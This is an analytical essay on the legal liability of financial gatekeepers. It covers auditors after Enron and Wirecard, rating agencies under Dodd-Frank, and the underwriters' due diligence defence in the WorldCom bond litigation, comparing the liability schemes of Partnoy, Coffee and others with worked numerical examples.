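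Fox suggests that Andersen may simply have been a badly run firm that the market had not yet driven out, because it accounted for a disproportionate number of the scandals. Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey tested this in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004) by comparing restatements by large clients of the major firms. They found no good evidence that Andersen's record was worse than its competitors'. Its failures were more spectacular, but the whole industry seems to have shared the underlying weakness.

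### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors, which the profession had largely done itself. It also barred audit firms from selling bookkeeping, computer system design and several other services to the companies they audit. Independent directors on a company's audit committee, rather than its managers, now appoint the auditor, and the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years. This rotation gives the new partner a reason to report a predecessor's mistakes, because staying silent could mean being blamed for them.

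The company being audited still chooses and pays its auditor. Fox describes the underlying problem as one of organisation. Gatekeepers are supposed to serve investors, but investors are too scattered to hire anyone, so managers did the hiring and the watchdogs became "the pets of those who feed them", in Coffee's phrase. A committee of directors can do this better than managers, but directors get much of their information from managers and may not welcome bad news either. Coffee wanted outside lawyers to certify companies' regular disclosures, while Fox preferred to have an investment bank check them and face limited liability for carelessness. Congress adopted neither idea.

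The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave investors longer to sue, but it did not reverse Central Bank of Denver or the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, and accounting firms kept their limited liability. It also did not require companies to change audit firms. Congress relied mainly on inspections and conflict-of-interest rules, and did not restore most of the private liability that Coffee thought had weakened.

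The main reform for analysts was a 2003 settlement in which ten large investment banks agreed to separate research from banking. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it did not make analysts noticeably more willing to criticise. The CFA Institute reports Leslie Boni's finding that the share of "sell" recommendations fell after the settlement, while "buy" recommendations stayed about level.

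### Wirecard and Evergrande

The Wirecard fraud suggests that Andersen's collapse did not teach auditors to protect their reputations. EY, formerly Ernst & Young, approved the German payments company's accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounting since 2015. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the accounts because it could not find €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in Asian banks, and the company filed for insolvency within days. The newspaper then reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, and had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

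The fraud collapsed almost at once after EY refused, which shows how much power an auditor has. The refusal also makes EY's earlier approvals harder to excuse, since writing to a bank is one of the easiest checks in auditing. Commerzbank and other German clients dropped EY, and in 2023 the German audit regulator fined it €500,000 and banned it from taking on new listed companies and similar clients for two years. EY's reputation suffered mostly in Germany, and its worldwide revenue rose from about $37 billion in 2020 to about $51 billion in 2024.

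PwC audited Evergrande, a Chinese property developer that defaulted in 2021. In 2024 China's securities regulator found that Evergrande's main subsidiary had overstated its revenue by 564 billion yuan, about $80 billion, over 2019 and 2020. Chinese authorities fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months. Dozens of Chinese companies replaced PwC that year. This is weak evidence that reputation disciplines auditors without the law, because many of the companies left while the punishment was pending, and officials had already told state-owned and listed companies to be cautious about hiring auditors with recent penalties.

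A large audit firm can lose much of its reputation and still keep its place in the market, because only four firms now audit most of the world's largest companies. A client that leaves one of them has at most three similar firms to choose from, all with scandals of their own, and some may already be selling it services that rule them out as its auditor. Governments also hesitate to destroy another large firm. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, American prosecutors accepted $456 million and a deferred prosecution instead of seeking a conviction.

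### Advisers who sell deniability

Some gatekeepers profit from a reputation for leniency. Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) studies the law firms, accountants and consultants that companies hire to design systems for obeying the law and to investigate when those systems fail. American prosecutors often give a company credit for accepting an outside monitor, and courts treat a board's reliance on outside experts as evidence that it did its duty. Executives therefore want an adviser that looks rigorous to prosecutors and judges, but they may not want one that stops a profitable practice or traces the blame to them.

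Advisers can maintain both reputations because outsiders rarely learn what they found or overlooked. An auditor's mistakes may show up in a restatement, but a bad internal investigation usually leaves no public trace. Executives can say they relied on respected experts, and the experts can say they relied on what the executives told them. Eckstein and Shapira call this buying "plausible deniability" with shareholders' money. Enron's use of Vinson & Elkins in 2001 looks like an early example.

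Lawsuits seldom change this arrangement. To get a case past its early stages, a plaintiff must show that the adviser acted in bad faith, which usually takes internal documents. Executives have the documents but fear what a lawsuit would reveal about their own conduct, and shareholders who want to sue cannot get them. The in pari delicto doctrine, which stops one wrongdoer from suing another, also blocks many of the company's own claims. Eckstein and Shapira propose that prosecutors give credit only when the adviser faces a real threat of liability or at least has to make its work public, and that shareholders get access to the records. They would cap damages so that advisers do not become too cautious.

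Better access for shareholders would not solve every case. Eckstein and Shapira acknowledge that shareholders may also profit when a company breaks the rules, for example by polluting. In such cases, nobody who pays the adviser wants it to be strict, and the people harmed by the pollution are not its customers.

### The American audit regulator in 2026

If reputation and lawsuits are weak, the inspections that Sarbanes-Oxley introduced matter more, but they have become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the PCAOB, which carries out the inspections, into the SEC, though the provision did not survive the Senate. Jim Logothetis became the PCAOB's chairman in January 2026 after four decades at EY (Dnews, *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens*, 2026). The board's budget for 2027 is $350 million, down from roughly $400 million in 2025 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves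 five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Cohn reported in August 2026 that the board also planned to close the office that represents investors (*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

The board still pursues enforcement. In September it won a federal case arising from disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including one for firms in the global networks (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

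The larger change is that Logothetis plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of control, as Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. A rule called QC 1000 requires audit firms to design quality controls and report on them to the PCAOB every year. In August, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) gave the rule's effective date as 15 December 2026. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes the board's proposal to drop some of the 2024 quality-control standards, including a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls. The SEC approved amendments to QC 1000 on 2 November.

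It is reasonable to inspect an audit firm's system rather than individual files, because inspectors can read only a small sample of files, while a better system improves every audit. But Andersen had a sound system on paper, with a standards group to settle hard questions. An inspector who read the Enron file could have seen that the audit team had gone ahead over the group's objections, while one who studied the firm's procedures would have had to ask how often partners ignored them.

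## How severe should a gatekeeper's liability be?

Partnoy in 2001 and Coffee in 2004 both argued that reputation alone could not keep gatekeepers honest, and proposed strict liability with a limit. Partnoy thought unlimited strict liability would make gatekeeping unprofitable, and Kraakman had objected in 1986 that it would deter gatekeepers too much. A gatekeeper that risks too much will raise its prices or stop offering the service, but one that risks little has no reason to check its clients. Coffee and Partnoy disagreed about where to set the limit and who should set it.

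### Partnoy's complaint about negligence

American law on share sales mostly holds gatekeepers to a negligence standard. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, accountants and other experts are liable for false statements in the parts of a company's offering documents that they vouched for, unless they investigated reasonably. Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, have a similar defence. A federal court examined it in the WorldCom case. The drafters of the securities laws considered strict liability, but added these defences as a compromise after intense opposition, particularly from underwriters.

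Partnoy argued in 2001 that the defences cost a lot and prevent little. Underwriters, for example, ask for detailed legal opinions that investors never see, and he thought these might mainly serve to support the underwriter's defence in court. The SEC tried to clarify what counts as a reasonable investigation by listing relevant factors, such as the type of company and security, but Partnoy knew of no case that a court had dismissed because of the list. He also thought the vague standard protected established firms, because an underwriter has a better defence if it relied on a famous law firm than on an unknown one. Famous firms can therefore charge more whether or not their work is better.

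Partnoy described much of his evidence as anecdotal. Work done to support a legal defence can also uncover fraud, since a lawyer who reads a contract only to document the review may still notice a problem. His stronger point is that arguing in court over whether the gatekeeper was careful is costly.

### A percentage or a multiple

Under Partnoy's rule, a gatekeeper would owe a fixed percentage of whatever the company pays investors for a fraud, however careful the gatekeeper had been. The company and the gatekeeper would agree on the percentage in advance and publish it. He used 10% as an example and suggested that the law set a minimum, either the gatekeeper's fee or somewhere between 1% and 5%. Each gatekeeper would be liable only for its own part of the documents, so a law firm would not normally pay for false accounts.

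Coffee wanted the auditor to insure the accounts up to a limit. Regulators would set it at a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue the auditor had recently received from the client. He preferred to keep a fault-based rule for lawyers.

To compare the rules, suppose a company pays its auditor $1.3 million a year for the audit and $3.2 million for consulting, the averages Partnoy cites from a study of 1,240 American companies. Investors' lawsuits settled for roughly $15 million to $25 million on average between 2000 and 2002, so the table shows settlements of $20 million and $200 million.

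| Rule | Auditor owes on $20 million | Auditor owes on $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, careful auditor | nothing | nothing |
| Negligence, careless auditor | up to $20 million | up to $200 million |
| Partnoy, 10% | $2 million | $20 million |
| Partnoy, minimum of 5% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Partnoy, minimum of 1% | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| Partnoy, minimum equal to the audit fee | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
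| Coffee, ten times the audit fee | $13 million | $13 million |
| Coffee, ten times all fees | $20 million | $45 million |

If the multiple applies only to audit fees, the auditor pays more under Coffee's rule than under a 10% share for settlements below $130 million, and less for larger ones. Partnoy complained that auditors would therefore take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. The complaint about small frauds holds only if the multiple is a fixed penalty. If it is a cap on insurance, as Coffee's comparison with an insurance policy implies, the auditor never pays more than the loss. The complaint about large frauds is harder to answer. Ten times Andersen's 2000 fees from Enron would have been about $260 million for the audit alone, or $520 million for all its work, while Enron's shareholders lost tens of billions.

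Partnoy also asked whether ten is the right multiple. If a fraud has a 20% chance of being discovered, a penalty of ten years' fees amounts to an expected loss of two years' fees. An auditor that hopes to keep the client for much longer than two years may still do better to sign. But fees are not all profit, and at a profit margin of 25%, two years' fees equal eight years' profit.

Coffee objected to a percentage mainly because it could bankrupt an audit firm. If a very large company lost $50 billion of its market value over false accounts, 10% would come to $5 billion. Partnoy replied that companies pay investors only a fraction of such losses. Apart from a $3.5 billion settlement by the travel and property company Cendant, the largest in his figures for 2000 to 2002 was $490 million. A 10% share of those settlements would have been costly for an audit firm but would not have bankrupted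 it.

Partnoy's measure has a different weakness. He would base the gatekeeper's share on the cash that the company actually pays, and a bankrupt company pays little. Banks, rather than Enron, paid most of the roughly $7 billion that Enron's investors recovered, so 10% of Enron's own payments would have cost Andersen almost nothing. Yet the main reason to pursue gatekeepers is that the wrongdoer may be unable to pay. Basing the share on the court's judgment instead would fix this in principle, but very few of these lawsuits reach a judgment.

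### Who should choose the figure?

Coffee did not trust auditors and their clients to agree on a percentage. Only four large audit firms were left, and he expected none of them to offer much more than the legal minimum. He thought investors would ignore the percentage during a bubble, and that managers would prefer an auditor with little at stake because it would be easier to persuade. Partnoy answered that smaller firms could compete with the big four by accepting a higher percentage, and that even inattentive investors can understand a single published number. He conceded that the objection about managers was serious and wanted a legal minimum for that reason.

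Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, would let gatekeepers set much more of their own liability. Under his "self-tailored liability", a gatekeeper would tell the government what screening it plans to do and how accurate it expects to be. It could choose how long to be bound, whether the government may publish its procedures, and whether breaking them brings civil or even criminal penalties. A strict auditor could then prove that it is strict by accepting a harsh penalty that a lax auditor would not risk.

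Partnoy thought Choi's proposal would be more expensive than the existing law, because someone would have to write a standard for each gatekeeper and courts would have to interpret them all. He also said that gatekeepers offered a choice of standards had usually settled on the same one. Coffee raised much the same doubt about Partnoy's percentages, and Partnoy accepted the history but argued that competition, rather than collusion, might explain it. Choi's proposal also depends on contracts that link everyone affected. Investors buy their shares through a chain of such contracts, but someone who dies from pills that a pharmacy sold to a dealer has no contract with the pharmacy. If pharmacies could choose their own penalties, no customer would be asking for a harsh one.

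The choice of measure also affects how a gatekeeper treats a client it suspects of misconduct. Ernst & Young received warnings about an accounting scheme at HealthSouth, an American hospital company, nearly a year before it came to light, but the firm's partners could not confirm the warnings. Partnoy suggests that an auditor in this position should be able to charge more or accept a smaller share of the liability. Under Coffee's rule, every extra dollar of fees raises the limit on liability by ten dollars. If the auditor thinks the chance of a large fraud is more than 10%, no fee is high enough to cover the risk, because each added dollar brings more than a dollar of expected liability.

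This looks more like an advantage in a gatekeeper, though Partnoy counts it as a defect. An auditor that cannot charge the client for the risk has to investigate further or resign, whereas one that keeps a suspected fraudster at a higher price still provides the signature that the fraud needs.

### When the gatekeeper cannot tell its clients apart

Hamdani asks what happens to clients when gatekeepers pass the cost of liability on to them. In a hypothetical market of 100 clients, 5 are fraudsters who will each cause $20 million of harm. The gatekeeper must pay for all of it and cannot tell who the fraudsters are, so it adds $1 million to every bill to cover the $100 million it expects to pay. The honest clients value the service at only $0.8 million more than it costs to provide, so they leave. The surcharge would then rise to $20 million for each fraudster. If the fraud brings in no more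 than the victims lose, the fraudsters have nothing to gain by staying, and the market closes.

The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars. Partnoy cites him for the point that gatekeepers charge for the average risk. Closing the market in the example may not be a mistake, because the 95 honest clients gained $76 million from the service, less than the $100 million of harm. Some of that harm, though, was money transferred from victims to fraudsters rather than lost.

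The same process can destroy a market worth keeping. Suppose 45 of the honest clients value the service at $0.8 million above cost and the other 50 at $1.5 million, for a total of $111 million. The 45 leave when the surcharge is $1 million. The gatekeeper must then spread $100 million over 55 clients, which raises the surcharge to about $1.8 million, and the other 50 leave too. The honest clients all leave even though the service is worth more to them in total than the harm, because each compares the surcharge only with its own benefit.

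Honest clients stay if the service is worth more to them than the surcharge, perhaps because the law requires them to use it. The liability then compensates victims but deters nobody. Each fraudster pays $1 million towards a $20 million fraud, and honest clients pay $95 million of the $100 million total.

The market can also survive if the gatekeeper has a way to check clients. Suppose a check costs $100,000 per client and exposes four fraudsters in five. Under strict liability for the whole loss, checking a client saves the gatekeeper an expected $800,000 (5% × 80% × $20 million), so it checks everyone and turns away four of the five fraudsters. The checks cost $10 million, and the remaining fraudster causes a $20 million loss. Spread over the remaining 96 clients, the total is about $310,000 each, and the honest clients stay. A check that exposed only two fraudsters in five would still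 keep the cost per client below $0.8 million.

Finally, the law can limit liability, but a low limit also weakens the incentive to check. The next table applies the rules to this market, assuming that the audit fee is $1.3 million and that courts can tell whether a gatekeeper checked.

| Rule | Does the gatekeeper check? | Frauds that succeed | Extra cost per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the whole loss | yes | 1 | $310,000 |
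| Coffee, up to ten times the audit fee | yes | 1 | $240,000 |
| Strict liability for 20% of the loss | yes | 1 | $150,000 |
| Partnoy, 10% | no | 5 | $100,000 |
| Partnoy, minimum of 5% | no | 5 | $50,000 |
| Negligence | yes | 1 | $100,000 |

At 10%, a check that saves victims $800,000 saves the gatekeeper only $80,000, which is less than it costs. In general, a gatekeeper will check only if

share of the loss it bears > cost of a check ÷ (fraud rate × detection rate × harm).

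In this market, the gatekeeper's share must be above 12.5% for the check to more than pay for itself. Partnoy's minimum of 1% to 5% would therefore lead gatekeepers to make only very cheap checks, such as sending a letter to a bank. Reputation could make up some of the difference. If each missed fraud also cost the gatekeeper $500,000 in lost business, the check would just pay for itself at 10%.

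Honest clients pay about the same under negligence as under the 10% rule, but four fewer frauds succeed under negligence. The comparison favours negligence because it assumes courts never make mistakes. If courts blamed careful gatekeepers for every fraud they missed, negligence would have the same effect as strict liability, but with added legal fees.

Sharing the loss among several gatekeepers creates a similar problem. If an auditor, a bank and a law firm each bear 10%, each will pay only for checks that save investors more than ten times their cost. *Multiple Gatekeepers* compares such gatekeepers to people who jointly cause an injury, and suggests reforms that would force them to cooperate. One firm could then bear a large enough share to make thorough checks worthwhile.

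### Paying gatekeepers who find fraud

Cunningham (2007) argues in *Beyond Liability* that the threat of liability can make gatekeepers less useful. Auditors have long resisted committing to look for fraud, and lawyers have resisted investigating before share sales, because a firm that shows it can do a task may be held liable for doing it badly. He proposes paying a bonus to gatekeepers that discover and correct false reporting they had no legal duty to find.

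His model compares what the gatekeeper gains by going along with a fraud to what it expects to lose. With the bonus included, the gatekeeper goes along only if

B > D × (E × L + R) + G,

where B is the benefit of going along, D the chance of detection, E the chance that legal action then succeeds, L the legal liability, R the damage to reputation and G the bonus for stopping the fraud.

Suppose an auditor would gain $1 million by going along with a client's misconduct. The chance of detection is 20%, and a lawsuit would then have a 50% chance of success. The liability would be $5 million and the loss of reputation $1.5 million. The expected loss is 0.2 × (0.5 × $5 million + $1.5 million), or $0.8 million, so the auditor signs. A bonus of more than $200,000 for refusing would change its decision. Without the bonus, the liability would have to exceed $7 million. The bonus can be much smaller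 than the increase in liability because the auditor is sure to receive the bonus but has only a 10% chance of paying the liability.

Cunningham suggests rough limits for the bonus. It should at least make up for what the individual partner would lose by offending a client, whose managers also influence the partner's next job. It should cost no more than the next best way of keeping partners honest, such as making them liable for one another's mistakes so that they watch each other. Managers had rewarded leniency with consulting work in the 1990s, and Cunningham wanted to use the same kind of incentive to reward strictness.

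Kraakman originally objected to rewards because nobody can verify that a refusal prevented a fraud. Cunningham's bonus mostly avoids this problem, because corrected accounts leave a record of what was wrong. Kraakman had become more open to rewards by 2007, when he and Hamdani suggested letting outside directors sue for a reward after false reporting came to light, if they could prove they had not been negligent.

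The bonus would also create problems. An auditor could skimp on the ordinary audit and then find the same errors as paid extra work, so someone would have to define its normal duties very precisely. The auditor might also exaggerate small mistakes. The company would probably have to pay the bonus, but managers who are committing fraud will not voluntarily reward the person who catches them. A public fund or a legal requirement could solve that. But Cunningham's main suggestion is that audit firms reward their own partners, which depends on the firm wanting its partners to be strict.

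### What happened when Congress exposed the rating agencies

Like auditors, credit rating agencies are usually paid by the companies they assess. Partnoy argued in 2001 that the agencies owed their success partly to regulation, because rules that refer to ratings create demand for them whether or not the ratings are good. An SEC rule also exempted the main agencies from expert liability under section 11 when companies quoted their ratings in offering documents.

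The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis, repealed that exemption. The agencies would have been liable for negligence, not strictly liable, because they could still defend themselves by showing they had made a reasonable investigation. Even so, the largest agencies refused to let companies include their ratings in offering documents. SEC rules required these documents to disclose any rating on which a sale depended, so the refusal blocked public sales of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans such as car loans. Within days, SEC staff told Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, that they would not recommend enforcement action against it for leaving the ratings out. They first granted this relief for six months, then extended it indefinitely in November.

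In Hamdani's model, a gatekeeper facing more liability raises its prices. The rating agencies did not need to, because refusing consent cost them almost nothing. They still sold ratings, which investors could read outside the offering documents. A closed market would have hurt the lenders and the SEC, so the SEC gave way first. The agencies escaped liability under the new rule before anyone had sued them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists among the strategy's recognised flaws that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

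Congress did not offer the rating agencies limited liability, so it is unknown whether they would have accepted it. An agency's fee is tiny compared with the value of the bonds it rates, so a single successful lawsuit could cost the agency far more than it earned from the rating. A limit like Coffee's would have capped that loss at ten years of fees.

The act also made it easier to sue rating agencies for fraud and gave the SEC more power over them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act passed and found no evidence that they became more accurate. The agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that did not default within a year, and their downgrades gave investors less information. These effects were stronger in industries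 where Fitch, the smallest of the three large agencies, had a small market share. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang attribute this to Moody's and Standard & Poor's having more reputation to protect in those industries.

This looks like a partial form of over-refusal. An agency that fears blame for missing a default can protect itself by lowering everyone's ratings, and honest companies then pay higher interest. But the study compares two periods, and the second followed a financial crisis that had embarrassed the agencies and might have made them more cautious without any new law. Its tests indicated that neither the business cycle nor differences between companies explained the results, but every large agency was subject to the act, so there was no unaffected agency for comparison. The study also provides little evidence about expert liability, which the agencies avoided because of the SEC's relief.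 It is better evidence about the threat of fraud suits and closer supervision.

### Matching the rule to the gatekeeper

A negligence rule works best when a court can easily tell what a proper check is. For example, EY failed to write to Wirecard's bank, and any accountant can say whether an auditor should have done so. For such checks, negligence gives gatekeepers enough reason to act and costs honest clients less than strict liability would.

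Strict liability works better when good checking depends on judgment that a court cannot easily reconstruct and the gatekeeper knows its clients well, as is true of auditors of large companies. Their share of the loss has to be large enough to make checking worthwhile, and Partnoy's suggested minimum is probably too low for anything but routine checks. Coffee's limit would give a stronger incentive in most cases, since a typical settlement is smaller than ten times the auditor's fees. Governments would also be willing to impose this penalty, because losing ten years' fees from one client would not threaten a large firm's survival, whereas a conviction might have threatened KPMG's.

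A gatekeeper that cannot tell honest clients from fraudsters can respond to strict liability only by raising its prices or turning people away, so it should not face strict liability unless the purpose is to compensate victims. It can still reasonably have a duty to act on red flags it has seen. Bonuses are most useful for discoveries beyond a gatekeeper's normal duties, when someone other than the suspect pays and the error leaves a record.

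These rules have little effect on a gatekeeper that can decline the liability and keep the business. Congress could have attached liability to the sale of the rating instead of to the agency's consent, so that an agency could avoid it only by giving up the fee. Some agencies might then have left the market, and Congress would have had to decide how many it was willing to lose.

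## Did the duty to investigate make underwriters stop WorldCom?

The rating agencies escaped liability because it depended on their consent, but Section 11 makes every underwriter of a registered public offering liable for false statements in the offering documents. A bank can avoid that risk only by turning down the work. WorldCom sold about $17 billion of bonds to the public under this rule in 2000 and 2001, and it filed for bankruptcy in July 2002.

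### How Section 11 applies to a bank

An underwriter buys newly issued shares or bonds from a company and resells them to investors. The company describes its business and finances in a registration statement. If that document contains a material falsehood or omission, buyers can sue the company, its directors, its auditor and its underwriters. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document. The company has almost no defence. An underwriter can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care, and its liability is capped at the total price of the securities it underwrote.

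For most of the document, the bank must show that it made a reasonable investigation and then had good grounds to believe what the document said. For parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited annual accounts, it needs to show only that it had no reasonable ground to think them false. The bank can therefore rely on the audited accounts unless something gives it cause for doubt, but it must investigate the unaudited quarterly figures. In both cases, the standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing their own property.

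*In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004), federal judge Denise Cote's main opinion on the banks' defences, reviews what earlier courts meant by a reasonable investigation. In BarChris (1968), the underwriters had asked sensible questions and accepted the answers, and the court held that they should have checked whether the answers were true. In 1971 another court said that underwriters must play "devil's advocate". The underwriters in that case passed "just barely", after studying the company's audit, questioning its main bank and going through the draft document line by line.

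Those courts assumed that banks had weeks to investigate. In the early 1980s the SEC let large companies use shelf registration, which means registering securities in advance and selling them at short notice. A company could then ask several banks for terms and start selling within hours. Banks warned the SEC that companies might prefer underwriters "willing to do less". The SEC replied that banks could study their regular clients throughout the year and were not forced to proceed before they had finished. But a bank that insisted on more time could still lose the deal to a rival.

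### What WorldCom hid

WorldCom's largest expense, about half of the total, was its line costs, the fees it paid other carriers to use their networks. It published the ratio of line costs to revenue as a measure of performance. During 2000 its managers improved the ratio by releasing $206 million that the company had set aside for late bills. The two sides in the lawsuit disagreed over whether the accounts from before 2001 were fraudulent, but neither disputed that the later ones were.

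By 2001 WorldCom had few reserves left to release. In late April, its staff moved $771 million of line costs into an entry labelled "prepaid capacity", which made a running cost look like an investment. Companies spread the cost of an investment over several years, so this immediately raised reported profit. On 26 April WorldCom announced first-quarter line costs of $4.1 billion, although an internal budget had projected $4.65 billion. It also announced $544 million more capital spending than its internal report showed.

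WorldCom had sold $5 billion of bonds in May 2000. Within three weeks of announcing the false results, it sold another $11.9 billion. CFO magazine called the second sale the largest bond deal ever by an American company and reported that investors had ordered at least twice the amount on offer.

### What the banks checked

The only written record of the banks' checks before the 2000 sale is a memorandum by their law firm, Cravath, Swaine & Moore. It covers nine days and records a phone call with Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, and the lawyers' review of board minutes, public filings, press releases and documents about a planned merger. A banker had drafted a detailed list of the risks to investors, but the banks removed it at WorldCom's request.

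The checks in 2001 were similar. Bankers and lawyers spoke to Sullivan on 30 April and again on 9 May, when they also questioned Andersen. Sullivan said he had nothing more to disclose, and Andersen said it had no accounting concerns. J.P. Morgan warned its bankers in its underwriting guide not to take a client's statements at face value.

The banks had studied WorldCom more critically as lenders. In February 2001 Bank of America, J.P. Morgan and Deutsche Bank lowered their internal ratings of its credit, citing its debts and falling prices for long-distance calls. WorldCom was then asking banks to renew a large credit line, and it offered a leading role in the bond sale to any bank that committed $800 million. J.P. Morgan made the commitment and quietly began buying protection against a WorldCom default. According to an internal email, the "greatest and principal concern" of the banker leading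 the bank's due diligence was that WorldCom might find out. The presentation to investors described WorldCom as having the strongest credit of any large broadband provider.

The banks had enough doubts about WorldCom to hedge their loans, but they did not question Sullivan any harder as a result. They argued, fairly, that hedging a loan is always prudent, and Cote's opinion identifies nobody at the banks who knew of the fraud.

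### Cote's ruling

The banks asked Cote to rule, without a trial, that they had been entitled to rely on Andersen. They cited its audits for the annual accounts and its comfort letters for the quarterly figures. In a comfort letter, an auditor tells underwriters that a limited review has found nothing wrong. Cote refused on both points in December 2004.

Judge Cote held that a red flag can oblige a bank to investigate even audited figures. WorldCom's line costs were 43% of its revenue in 1999, while the investors' expert put the equivalent figures for its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint, at 46.8% and 53.2%. The banks objected that these numbers were public and that nobody else had seen signs of fraud in them. Cote answered that underwriters are supposed to apply their expertise to public information. The banks' more serious objection was that the expert had counted the competitors' costs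 of running their own lines but not WorldCom's. Cote left that issue for a jury.

Cote did not treat every warning as a red flag. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares and faced ruin if their price collapsed. The banks knew this, since some of them had lent him money. She ruled that his debts gave him a motive to cheat but did not give the banks reason to think he would.

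The SEC had decided in 1979 that auditors would not face Section 11 liability for reviewing quarterly figures, because a review does not test a company's records as an audit does. It had also said that underwriters would still have to investigate those figures themselves. Cote therefore held that a comfort letter is useful evidence of care but not an expert's statement, and cannot establish the defence alone. The banks complained that they would have to hire accountants to repeat the auditor's work. She replied that a bank can do much more than collect a letter without auditing the company again. If it finds red flags and cannot resolve them, she wrote, it must "demand disclosure, withdraw from the underwriting process, or bear the risk of liability".

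The banks' last argument was that WorldCom had hidden the fraud so well that no investigation would have found it. Legally this made no difference, because a bank that doesn't investigate has no defence, even if it would have found nothing. If it does investigate properly, it is safe even if it misses a fraud. Courts therefore don't have to guess what an investigation would have uncovered.

The evidence is mixed on whether underwriters could have stopped WorldCom. Andersen had much better access than any bank and missed the fraud. WorldCom's internal auditors also missed it in a review of capital spending completed in about January 2002. They discovered it that spring, after a manager mentioned "prepaid capacity." One of the auditors had never heard the term, so he searched the company's books with new software and found the fraudulent transfers within hours. He thought anyone who had asked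 for the documents behind the entries could also have found them, because no such documents existed. WorldCom would probably not have opened its books to a bank, but a bank could have asked for the line-cost budget, and a refusal would have been a good reason to withdraw.

### Who paid

No jury decided whether the banks had been careful enough. Citigroup, which owned the lead underwriter Salomon Smith Barney, settled in May 2004 for $2.58 billion, or $1.64 billion after tax according to PBS News Hour (2004). J.P. Morgan turned down an offer to settle for $1.37 billion that month and paid $2 billion in March 2005. Cote's ruling was only one reason J.P. Morgan paid more. A jury had also just convicted Ebbers, and The New York Sun's *J.P. Morgan Chase To Pay $2 Billion In WorldCom Case* reported that Cote had suggested in a footnote to another ruling that the bank might owe more than the $5.1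 billion of bonds it had helped to sell.

Ten former outside directors agreed in January 2005 to pay $54 million, a third of it from their own pockets (Los Angeles Times, *WorldCom Directors Settle Lawsuit*), but the court rejected the deal. The settlements Cote approved that September included up to $55 million from former directors and $65 million from Andersen, which was almost defunct by then (PropertyCasualty360, 2005). Banks paid nearly all of the settlements, which totaled more than $6.1 billion.

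CFO reported that investors had recovered more than half of the damages they sought, whereas lenders in such cases typically settle for a few cents on the dollar. Investors still lost more than they recovered. In March 2004 the bonds from the 2001 sale traded at 35 cents on the dollar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of WorldCom Bankers Is Reported* (2004), which implies a loss of about $7.7 billion on that sale alone. Many of the about 830,000 investors covered by the settlements had instead bought existing shares on the market. Section 11 did not help them because it protects only people who can trace their purchase to the faulty registration statement.

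### Why the threat did not work in 2001

The banks' fees were tiny compared with what they later paid. Bank of America expected to earn at most about $3 million from a joint lead role in the 2001 sale. A bank facing a bill the size of J.P. Morgan's would have been better off refusing the job if the chance of having to pay exceeded 0.15%. Lead banks also hoped for other work. According to the Las Vegas Sun, a court-appointed examiner found that Ebbers had given Citigroup work worth more than $100 million in fees between 1996 and 2002, in return for shares in new companies that made him over $12 million. Even if refusing had lost Citigroup all of those fees, it would have been better off refusing once the chance of its eventual bill passed about 4%.

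A penalty deters only if the people making the decision expect it. In 2001 the banks had little reason to expect one this large, because courts had rarely ruled on the due diligence defence and no case had cost underwriters so much. They also believed that Andersen's approval protected them. The individual bankers, like Andersen's partners, stood to lose far less than their firms.

### Did banks change afterwards?

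If surprise was the problem, the settlements should have made banks more careful. *Breaking the Banks* (2005) reported that the ruling had already "prodded" them to rethink how they raise capital, but that was an early impression. *IPO Gatekeeper Liability*, a preliminary draft by Emily Strauss (2025), has more systematic evidence, though it covers companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Strauss examined about 3,800 of these offerings and found 261 lawsuits under the Securities Act between 2000 and 2019. About 80% of the suits named an underwriter, but she could identify only seven investment banks that contributed to a settlement.

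One reason is that companies promise to reimburse their underwriters. Several courts have held these promises unenforceable, but the parties rarely contest them, so the company usually pays for everyone. This weakens the threat of liability, though less so when the company is bankrupt and can't keep its promise, which is when investors most need someone else to sue.

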